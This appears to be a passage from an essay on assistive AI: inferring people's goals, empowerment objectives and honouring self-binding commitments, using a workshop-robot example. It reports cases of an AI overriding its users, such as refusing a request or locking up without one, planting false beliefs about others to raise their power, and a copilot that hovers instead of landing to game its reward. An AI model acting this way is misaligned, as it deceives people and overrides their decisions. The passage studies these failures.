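The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving this difference halves the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that, as a goal becomes more valuable to someone, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become attractive again, and c measures how strongly this holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but their experiments agreed with the result. The inferred goal was more accurate when the assumed pilot more closely resembled the real players.

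This is good news for anyone trying to improve models of people, but it limits only the error in the inferred goal. As Hong and colleagues point out, a small error in the goal can have large consequences in some environments. In the plank example, an increase in the robot's confidence from 90% to 92% can be enough to make it cut.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Most inference methods assume that people know what they want and usually choose well, with occasional random slips. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that real irrationality sometimes makes goals easier to infer and sometimes harder, but that these differences are small compared with the harm from assuming the wrong kind of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they never look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A robot that assumes people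 make only occasional random slips concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the better one.

In Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, people don't yet know what they like. A simulated person has 50 rounds to find out which of four options is best. In each round the person asks for an option, the robot provides that one or another, and the person finds out whether it was any good. The robot sees only the requests. The table shows how much the robot's help added to the person's total reward:

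| How the person really chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever has worked best so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
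| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that people already know what they like made the robot worse than no robot for all but one type of learner. For three of the five types, this assumption left the robot with a worse estimate of the person's preferences after five requests than before it had seen any. The person who switches after every failure learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because each request tells the robot whether the last option worked. (Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss in the last row, even with the right model, to imperfect training.)

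Laidlaw and colleagues compared models of people with real Minecraft players, who on average finished 42% of a house in five minutes. Simulated players trained only to build well finished at least 96% but were poor at predicting real players' next actions. Those trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly, finishing no more than 18%. The best model that combined imitation with planning finished 44%, and the combined models seemed to produce the best assistants.

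The researchers suggest that the same approach could train chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the task was completed. This would make simulated users easy to produce, but an assistant trained on users who are more patient or articulate than real people might learn habits that don't suit real people. Language models have also done poorly in tests of whether they can predict what people know, which is another reason for caution.

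### People who change their behaviour

A robot's presence can make even an accurate model of a person wrong. Chan and colleagues prove this for a person who always asks for whatever has worked best so far, helped by a robot that provides whatever the person has asked for most often. If the better option disappoints a few times early on, both can settle on the worse one and never try the other again. The robot's predictions are then perfect, so the mistake stays hidden unless one of them tries the other option. In a version where the robot can act before the person, robots with the right model first tried all the options, without being told to, so that the person could learn about them. They then watched what the person chose before settling on one.

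In Heitzig and Potham's model, people react to what the robot has already done but not to its overall policy, which they can't observe. After a few months with the robot in a workshop, however, real people will have a good idea of that policy. If they learn that the robot always opens the storeroom when asked, they may stop carrying their own keys, and a model based on their old habits will underestimate how much they now depend on the robot.

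A robot can also change people's behaviour on purpose. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. Suppose two people would each hoard timber if they expected the other to do so. The robot could raise their combined power by assuring each that the other never hoards, whether or not this is true. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. The penalty would discourage lies but wouldn't correct errors in the robot's model.

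### Do measures without goals avoid these errors?

A robot that uses a measure such as empowerment doesn't estimate anyone's goal, so it avoids the mistakes with the blocks and the peanuts. This is an advantage when there are many possible goals and little evidence.

Methods that protect people's options without knowing their goals still need a list of the people, the actions each can take, and a model of what those actions do. All four objectives in Disempower-Grid also assume that the user acts at random. Counting reachable states assumes, in addition, that only the user's actions affect where the user can go, which Yang and colleagues note is false when a bystander is present.

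A robot's assumptions about how a person behaves can determine what the robot does. Suppose a robot can close a safety gate at the top of a staircase where a toddler is playing. If it assumes that the toddler plans perfectly, it will expect the gate only to remove options, because a perfect planner never falls. If it assumes that the toddler moves at random, it will expect the gate to prevent a fall that could take away far more options.

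Heitzig and Potham's measure uses a more realistic model of behaviour, but they warn that flaws in training could make such a model convenient but inaccurate. For example, if the robot's model overestimates how many visitors will try the unlocked storeroom door, the robot gets a high score without leaving a note.

Measures that don't use people's goals also leave out some useful evidence. If a bystander keeps walking up to a blocked hallway, a robot that infers goals can work out that they want to get through. None of the four objectives in Disempower-Grid would use this evidence. These measures are safer when the main risk is getting someone's goal wrong, but not when the model leaves someone out or is wrong about what people can do.

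### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to make the model broader than seems necessary. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few, and Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people had more choices rather than fewer. Both make the robot less confident in its conclusions, but they also slow its learning and require more computation. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Adding goals also lowers the probability of those already on the list. As in the example with 100 books, a long list of goals that don't need the key can leave the robot with little reason to return it.

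Another remedy is to plan for the worst case by picking the option that risks falling least short of the best choice. In the workshop, this works better than assuming that nobody can reach the shelf, which leads the robot to keep the key. At a coefficient of 4, if everyone can reach the shelf, the totals are 3 for the shelf, 1.33 for the pocket and 1 for the hook. If nobody can, they are 0.33, 1.33 and 1. The shelf can therefore fall short of the best choice by at most 1 point, compared with 1.67 for the pocket and 2 for the hook, so the robot chooses the shelf without estimating how many people can reach it. But if the designer adds a far-fetched possibility with a large enough loss, that possibility alone can determine the choice.

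Heitzig and Potham's robot limits how hard it maximizes. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where the score is in bits. A low β reduces the damage when the scores are wrong, but it also leads to more bad choices when they are right. If the robot scored the three places for the key only by the visitor's power, the probabilities would be:

| Where the key ends up | β = 1 | β = 5 |
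|---|---|---|
| On its hook | 55% | 97% |
| On a high shelf | 27% | 3% |
| In the robot's pocket | 18% | 0.4% |

At β = 1, the robot leaves with the key almost one time in five even though its scores are correct.

Asking people avoids some of this guesswork but takes time, and people make mistakes when they answer. In Heitzig and Potham's model of confirmation, the robot acts only if the person gives an order and then confirms it a set number of times. Otherwise it starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's ability to get what they want is:

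| Confirmations after the order | Person errs 10% of the time | Person errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.830 |

A person who makes more mistakes benefits from being asked for confirmation more often, but only up to a point. If they are wrong half the time, asking only wastes time. Asking could also become a waste of time if people got so used to it that they began to approve everything.

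The robot also can't ask someone who hasn't arrived yet, but it can ask its user who else comes to the workshop. The user may name someone the designer never thought of, whom the robot can then add to its model. Broader sets of goals, worst-case planning and limited maximization can't add a missing person to the model.

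## When people choose to give up options

A robot that asks people what they want will sometimes get a request for fewer options. Suppose someone who lives above the workshop keeps getting up at night to work on unfinished chairs. To make themselves sleep, they ask the robot to lock the workshop at ten every evening and keep the key until six. The considerate reward counts locking up as a loss, because the person can no longer build or repair anything at night. With a large enough caring coefficient, the robot refuses the request and leaves the key within reach, so the person takes it at midnight and goes back to work.

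Even a robot that is right about the person's goals and abilities can make this mistake if it assumes they will choose well once the door is open.

People give up options in many ordinary ways. Someone who promises to help a friend move house gives up a free Saturday. Marriage and contracts rule out much more. Gamblers in many countries can sign up for self-exclusion, after which casinos or betting sites turn them away for a set period. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about people who get rash when drunk and tell their servants beforehand to take them away from the party.

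### Giving up one option to gain others

The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that full freedom has to include the freedom to bind oneself. A promise is useful because other people act on it. Suppose a neighbour will lend the workshop's user a lathe for a month, but only if it is sure to come back. The user tells the robot to return the lathe on the 30th, whatever the user says by then. This removes the option of keeping the lathe but adds everything the user can make with it in a month. A robot that considers only the user's options on the 30th will count returning the lathe as a loss, because the user can make less without it. The neighbour won't lend the lathe if they expect the robot to keep it.

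The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 that extra options can hurt people even though nobody has to take them. Choosing takes effort, and people who could have chosen otherwise become responsible for the result. Other people may also treat someone differently because they have an option. Schelling's example is the "voluntary" lie-detector test, where anyone who refuses seems to have something to hide. A job applicant may be better off if no such test exists than if they can refuse one.

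*Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) describes Dworkin's reply to Rawls, who thought people behind the veil of ignorance could safely ask for the most extensive liberty because nobody has to use it. Dworkin answered that everyone gets the same liberty, so somebody who never pollutes still has to live with neighbours who do.

The usual argument works for an option that tempts nobody, is easy to ignore and doesn't change how other people behave. Most things in a storeroom are like that, so Dworkin's examples don't undermine the general case for keeping options open.

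### Binding oneself against oneself

Schelling writes mainly about people who want to frustrate their own later wishes. Someone who expects to want a film tonight normally books a hotel room with a television, but someone else asks for a room without one for the same reason. A robot that predicts only what its user will want tonight can't tell these two people apart.

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster sorts such cases by why and how people bind themselves. People do it to guard against passions, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, where a plan stops looking attractive as the time to carry it out approaches. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or avoid learning about them.

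Courts do little to help people bind themselves. As Schelling describes American law, somebody can't check into a weight-loss camp and legally bind the managers to keep them there. A binding promise needs a second party, because people can always release themselves from promises they make to themselves. People therefore rely on private devices, such as leaving credit cards at home or betting a friend that they will quit smoking. A robot that keeps the key until six would be an unusually reliable one.

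### A menu that gets worse when it grows

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, work out what such a person's preferences look like. Their person chooses a menu in the morning and an item from it at lunchtime. The items are lotteries, and the ranking of menus satisfies four axioms:

- Order: the person can rank all menus consistently, as in Kreps's theorem.
- Continuity: very small changes to the menus don't reverse a strict preference.
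- Independence: if A is better than B, then a mixture of A with some menu C is better than the same mixture of B with C.
- Set betweenness: if A is at least as good as B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B.

The first three carry over from the standard theory of choice under risk. Set betweenness is the new one, and it lets extra items do harm. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking satisfies all four exactly when it gives each menu A the value:

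U(A) = max [ u(x) + v(x) ] − max v(y), where both maxima are over the items on A

Here u(x) is how good item x is when it is the only option, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The person picks the item with the highest u + v. If the person picks x when the most tempting item on the menu is y, the cost of self-control is v(y) − v(x).

Suppose that for the person above the workshop, a night's sleep has a u of 10 and a night's work has a u of 4. Sleep isn't tempting, so its v is 0. Work has a v of 3 on a mild night and 8 on a bad one.

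| Menu | Value on a mild night | Value on a bad night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep only (door locked) | 10 | 10 |
| Sleep or work (key on its hook) | 7, and the person sleeps | 4, and the person works |
| Work only | 4 | 4 |

On a mild night, u + v is 10 for sleep and 7 for work. The person stays in bed but loses 3 points by resisting work. On a bad night, u + v is 10 for sleep and 12 for work, so they go downstairs to work and get the 4 points it is worth. The smaller menu is better on both nights.

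Kreps's theorem assumes the opposite, that a menu is never worse than any part of it. Someone who judged menus by their best item would value the first two rows equally, at 10.

The mild night is harder for a robot to get right. The person sleeps whether or not the key is on its hook, so the robot can't tell from their behavior that having the key there made them worse off. Its only evidence of that is their request to lock the door.

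An older model, published by Robert Strotz in 1955, describes the same person as having different preferences in the evening and at midnight, as if they were two people. Gul and Pesendorfer note that removing an option can then never be a clear improvement, because one of the two loses by it. In their own model, preferences stay the same and the person is better off without the temptation. The two models predict the same behaviour if the person always gives in to temptation, so watching them give in can't show whether the lock makes them better off or only favours one set of preferences over the other.

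Set betweenness also rules out some familiar kinds of temptation. Suppose the workshop and a television each take 3 points of self-control to resist. The formula counts only the most tempting item, so a menu with sleep and both temptations is still worth 7. If temptations add up, that menu is worth 4, less than a menu with sleep and either temptation alone, which violates set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge this possibility and exclude it to keep the theory simple. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2008) argue that the axiom rules out too much and propose weaker axioms.

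A designer still has to find out whether a particular person wants commitment or flexibility. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests offering both. People who foresee temptation will pay to restrict their options, those unsure what they will need will pay to keep their options open, and those who foresee neither problem will pay for neither. But some people who would benefit from a commitment don't ask for one. In the model of *Commitment and Self-Control*, people whose temptations lie further in the future may not want to commit.

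### What happens when an AI system protects choice

The clearest experimental example comes from the lunar lander study by Du and colleagues. Their copilot's reward is:

reward = task reward + c · the pilot's empowerment

As described earlier, the copilot hovered instead of letting the pilot land when c was too large. Suppose a landing is worth 100 points, and staying up adds 1 point of empowerment at each of the 300 steps that remain. Hovering then scores higher than landing whenever c is above 1/3. Du and colleagues explained that the study needed the landing reward because empowerment alone can lead to failed assistance. In another of their examples, the person's goal is inside a tunnel, and reaching it means giving up room to move.

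The landing reward works because everyone who plays the game wants to land. It relies on an assumption about the pilot's goal, which the method was meant to avoid. Nobody can write an equivalent reward for everything a stranger might want to commit to.

Heitzig and Potham try to get the right behaviour from the objective itself, which is people's power to attain many possible goals. Their robot asks for confirmation in case an order is a slip, but with irreversible orders it has a second reason: waiting leaves the person able to change their mind for longer. It does obey in the end, because otherwise the person could never attain that goal. For a patient person who gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the best number of matching orders, counting the first, is roughly:

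ln(1 − γ) / ln ε

At an error rate of 10%, this gives the single confirmation mentioned earlier for γ = 0.99, and one more for γ = 0.999.

Asking people to confirm a choice protects them against slips but not against temptation. In the model, the person wants the same thing throughout and each mistake is independent of the last, so two wrong answers in a row happen only 1% of the time. But somebody who wants the key at midnight will still want it ten seconds later, and will confirm however many times the robot asks. Asking again helps only if their state of mind has changed in the meantime.

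Heitzig and Potham also prove that it is worthwhile for their robot to bind itself. Suppose the robot will open the storeroom at eight tomorrow, but a builder thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will. Ordering timber from a shop works 70% of the time, so the builder does that instead of waiting for the robot. If the robot makes a binding promise to open at eight, it does just what it would have done anyway, but the builder can now rely on it and is sure to succeed.

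The proof generalizes this. A person who knows the robot's plan can always act as they would have without knowing it, so the promise never makes them worse off, and it usually helps. The theorem assumes one perfectly rational person whose goals don't depend on whether the robot is bound. It covers only the robot's promises, but a robot that can bind itself can also hold a person to their own commitments.

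Whether Heitzig and Potham's robot would agree to lock the workshop depends on what else the person might want. Suppose the possible goals are a night's work and a night's sleep. With the key on its hook, someone who wants to work always can, but someone who wants to sleep manages it only 40% of the time. The sum of the squared success rates is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 with the key available and 0 + 1 = 1 with the door locked, so the robot would leave the key out. Now add two goals that depend on sleep, such as passing a driving test and finishing a job by noon. The sums become 1.48 with the key available and 3 with the door locked, so the robot would lock the door.

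Whether the person asked makes no difference in either case. A robot that relies on this measure alone can lock up somebody's workshop without a request, or ignore a request to do so. Heitzig and Potham expect something similar with dangerous objects, which their robot would hand over only if it thinks people most probably won't harm themselves. The robot would rely on a prediction about people and give no separate weight to what they have decided.

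### Rules for honouring a commitment

One proposal is to treat binding oneself as another option worth protecting. At ten in the evening, the person can choose between a night with the key and a night without it, and a robot that insists on leaving the key out takes away the second choice. This gives the right result at ten, but a robot that recalculates people's options at every step will find at midnight that the person could now do more with the key, and hand it over. To prevent this, the rule has to specify when the robot counts the person's options.

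Another proposal is to judge whole plans instead of single steps. The month with the lathe then counts as a gain, even though the robot takes the lathe back at the end. This approach also supports quitting smoking, since a smoker who dies early loses every later option. But the same reasoning can justify locking up anybody whose habits are bad for them. It also handles marriage poorly, because a marriage rules out many other possible lives, and an agent that counts those as losses misunderstands why people marry.

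A robot could also grant requests that are informed and repeated. Schelling mentions that lawmakers could require people to ratify a contract three times, at set intervals, to keep them from signing in haste. Suppose somebody with a passing enthusiasm for early nights would ask for the lock on 20% of evenings, and somebody with a settled wish would ask on 95%. If the robot requires the request on three separate evenings, it would grant the lock to 0.8% of people like the first and 86% of people like the second. This works only if the evenings are independent, but one bad mood can last a week. Requests for release must also be repeated on three separate evenings. Otherwise a well-informed person could get the lock released at midnight by asking over and over.

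The last proposal is to keep a way back. On a mild night, the key on its hook costs the person 3 points. But a pipe might burst, and being locked out of the workshop then would cost them 100. A lock that opens ten minutes after somebody presses a button would bring this down to 10. If the urge to work passes within ten minutes, the average losses per night are:

| | Burst pipe 1 night in 50 | Burst pipe 1 night in 10 |
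|---|---|---|
| Key on its hook | 2.94 | 2.7 |
| Locked until six | 2 | 10 |
| Opens after ten minutes | 0.2 | 1 |

The delayed lock does best by a wide margin. Legislatures use the same device when they require two readings of a bill. Schelling explains that a delay keeps people from acting on an impulse that fades before the wait is over. It would help a gambler much less if the craving lasted for days, which is a good reason for self-exclusion to run for months.

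Some commitments lose their value if there is any way out of them. A robber has no reason to threaten a shopkeeper if he knows the safe can't open before morning, but if it could open after ten minutes, he might just wait. The neighbour with the lathe would not lend it to someone who could cancel the promise to return it. For vows that concern only the person who makes them, letting that person out after a delay seems the best default. Where others rely on the commitment, they should have a say in any release.

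### When the later self objects

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The earlier order is about as good as evidence gets, because it anticipates the later plea and tells the crew not to obey it.

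Schelling's example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, and he pleads with them to stop. Nobody in the audience doubts that the sailors were right. Elster suggests generally siding with the earlier self because it makes plans that take the later self into account, while the later self thinks only about the moment. Schelling likewise expects surgeons to continue operating on a patient who can't have an anaesthetic if the patient has signed a request that they ignore any screaming.

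But Schelling gradually loses confidence in the easy answer. Ahab would probably thank the sailors afterwards, but he would no longer feel the pain, so his thanks wouldn't show that it was worth it. People think about these cases while calm and awake, so they overlook the self that would rather stay in bed. Both selves may be genuine, in which case the question is how to treat them fairly. The earlier self can also be the worse one, as it would be if Mr Hyde bound Dr Jekyll.

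Facts can also change after someone gives up an option. Schelling imagines a person who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking, then learns that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. The person now objects to the arrangement for a reason their earlier self never considered, and enforcing it would serve neither the earlier self nor the present one.

One possible test is therefore whether the person foresaw their present objection when they made the earlier request. Schelling suggests that when someone who has asked to be confined screams for release, an inspector should find out why. If they only want cigarettes, they stay confined. The workshop robot could likewise keep the key if its user wants to finish the chair, which they foresaw, and open the door if they smell smoke or a customer has just called needing the chair by morning. The user may lie about the call, but with a delayed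 lock the robot doesn't have to judge, because anyone with a real reason can wait ten minutes.

There is a further reason for caution when an AI system enforces the commitment. If a robot refuses its user's order because of what the user said last week, an observer cannot tell whether it is honouring that request or has stopped obeying. An error in its memory or judgement could cause the same refusal. The robot should therefore accept only narrow commitments with an end date, and none that limits anybody's ability to switch it off.

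The case for overriding people's present wishes is even weaker when they haven't asked for this in advance. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether AI companions should cater to their users' immediate preferences or challenge them when that supports a longer-term benefit. A companion can challenge a user by raising the matter and leaving the decision to them. If it overrode the user without an earlier request, it would have only its own opinion about whether to trust the user's present or future self.

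### Pressure, and people who never agreed

Once people can bind themselves, others can demand that they do. Schelling considers this the strongest objection to making vows enforceable. A judge in Los Angeles offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to sterilization. Schelling also imagines a form, handed out with marriage licences, on which couples could give up the right to divorce forever. Either partner could ask the other to sign as proof of love, and nobody could tell who had signed freely.

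Requiring people to repeat a request doesn't protect them from coercion, because the pressure is usually still there the second time. It would help more to let people cancel a vow in private, after a delay, so that an employer or a spouse gains little by extracting one. But an honest lender couldn't rely on such a vow either, which hurts people who want to prove they are reliable. A robot that can't tell these people from those being coerced could allow private cancellation for anything that concerns a person's body, movements or relationships, and reserve firm commitments for property and money.

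Many commitments also bind other people. Ulysses, for example, put wax in his rowers' ears. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the book that contains *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster (2000) recalls the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip remarking that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding.

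Suppose a person who lives above a workshop asks a robot to lock it at night and keep their key until six, to help them sleep. The lock may also keep out a member who works nights and never asked for this help. The request is good evidence that the person who made it wants fewer options, but it is no evidence about anyone else, so the robot should count the night worker's loss in full. The robot can usually avoid the conflict by giving the night worker a key and keeping only the other person's key until six.
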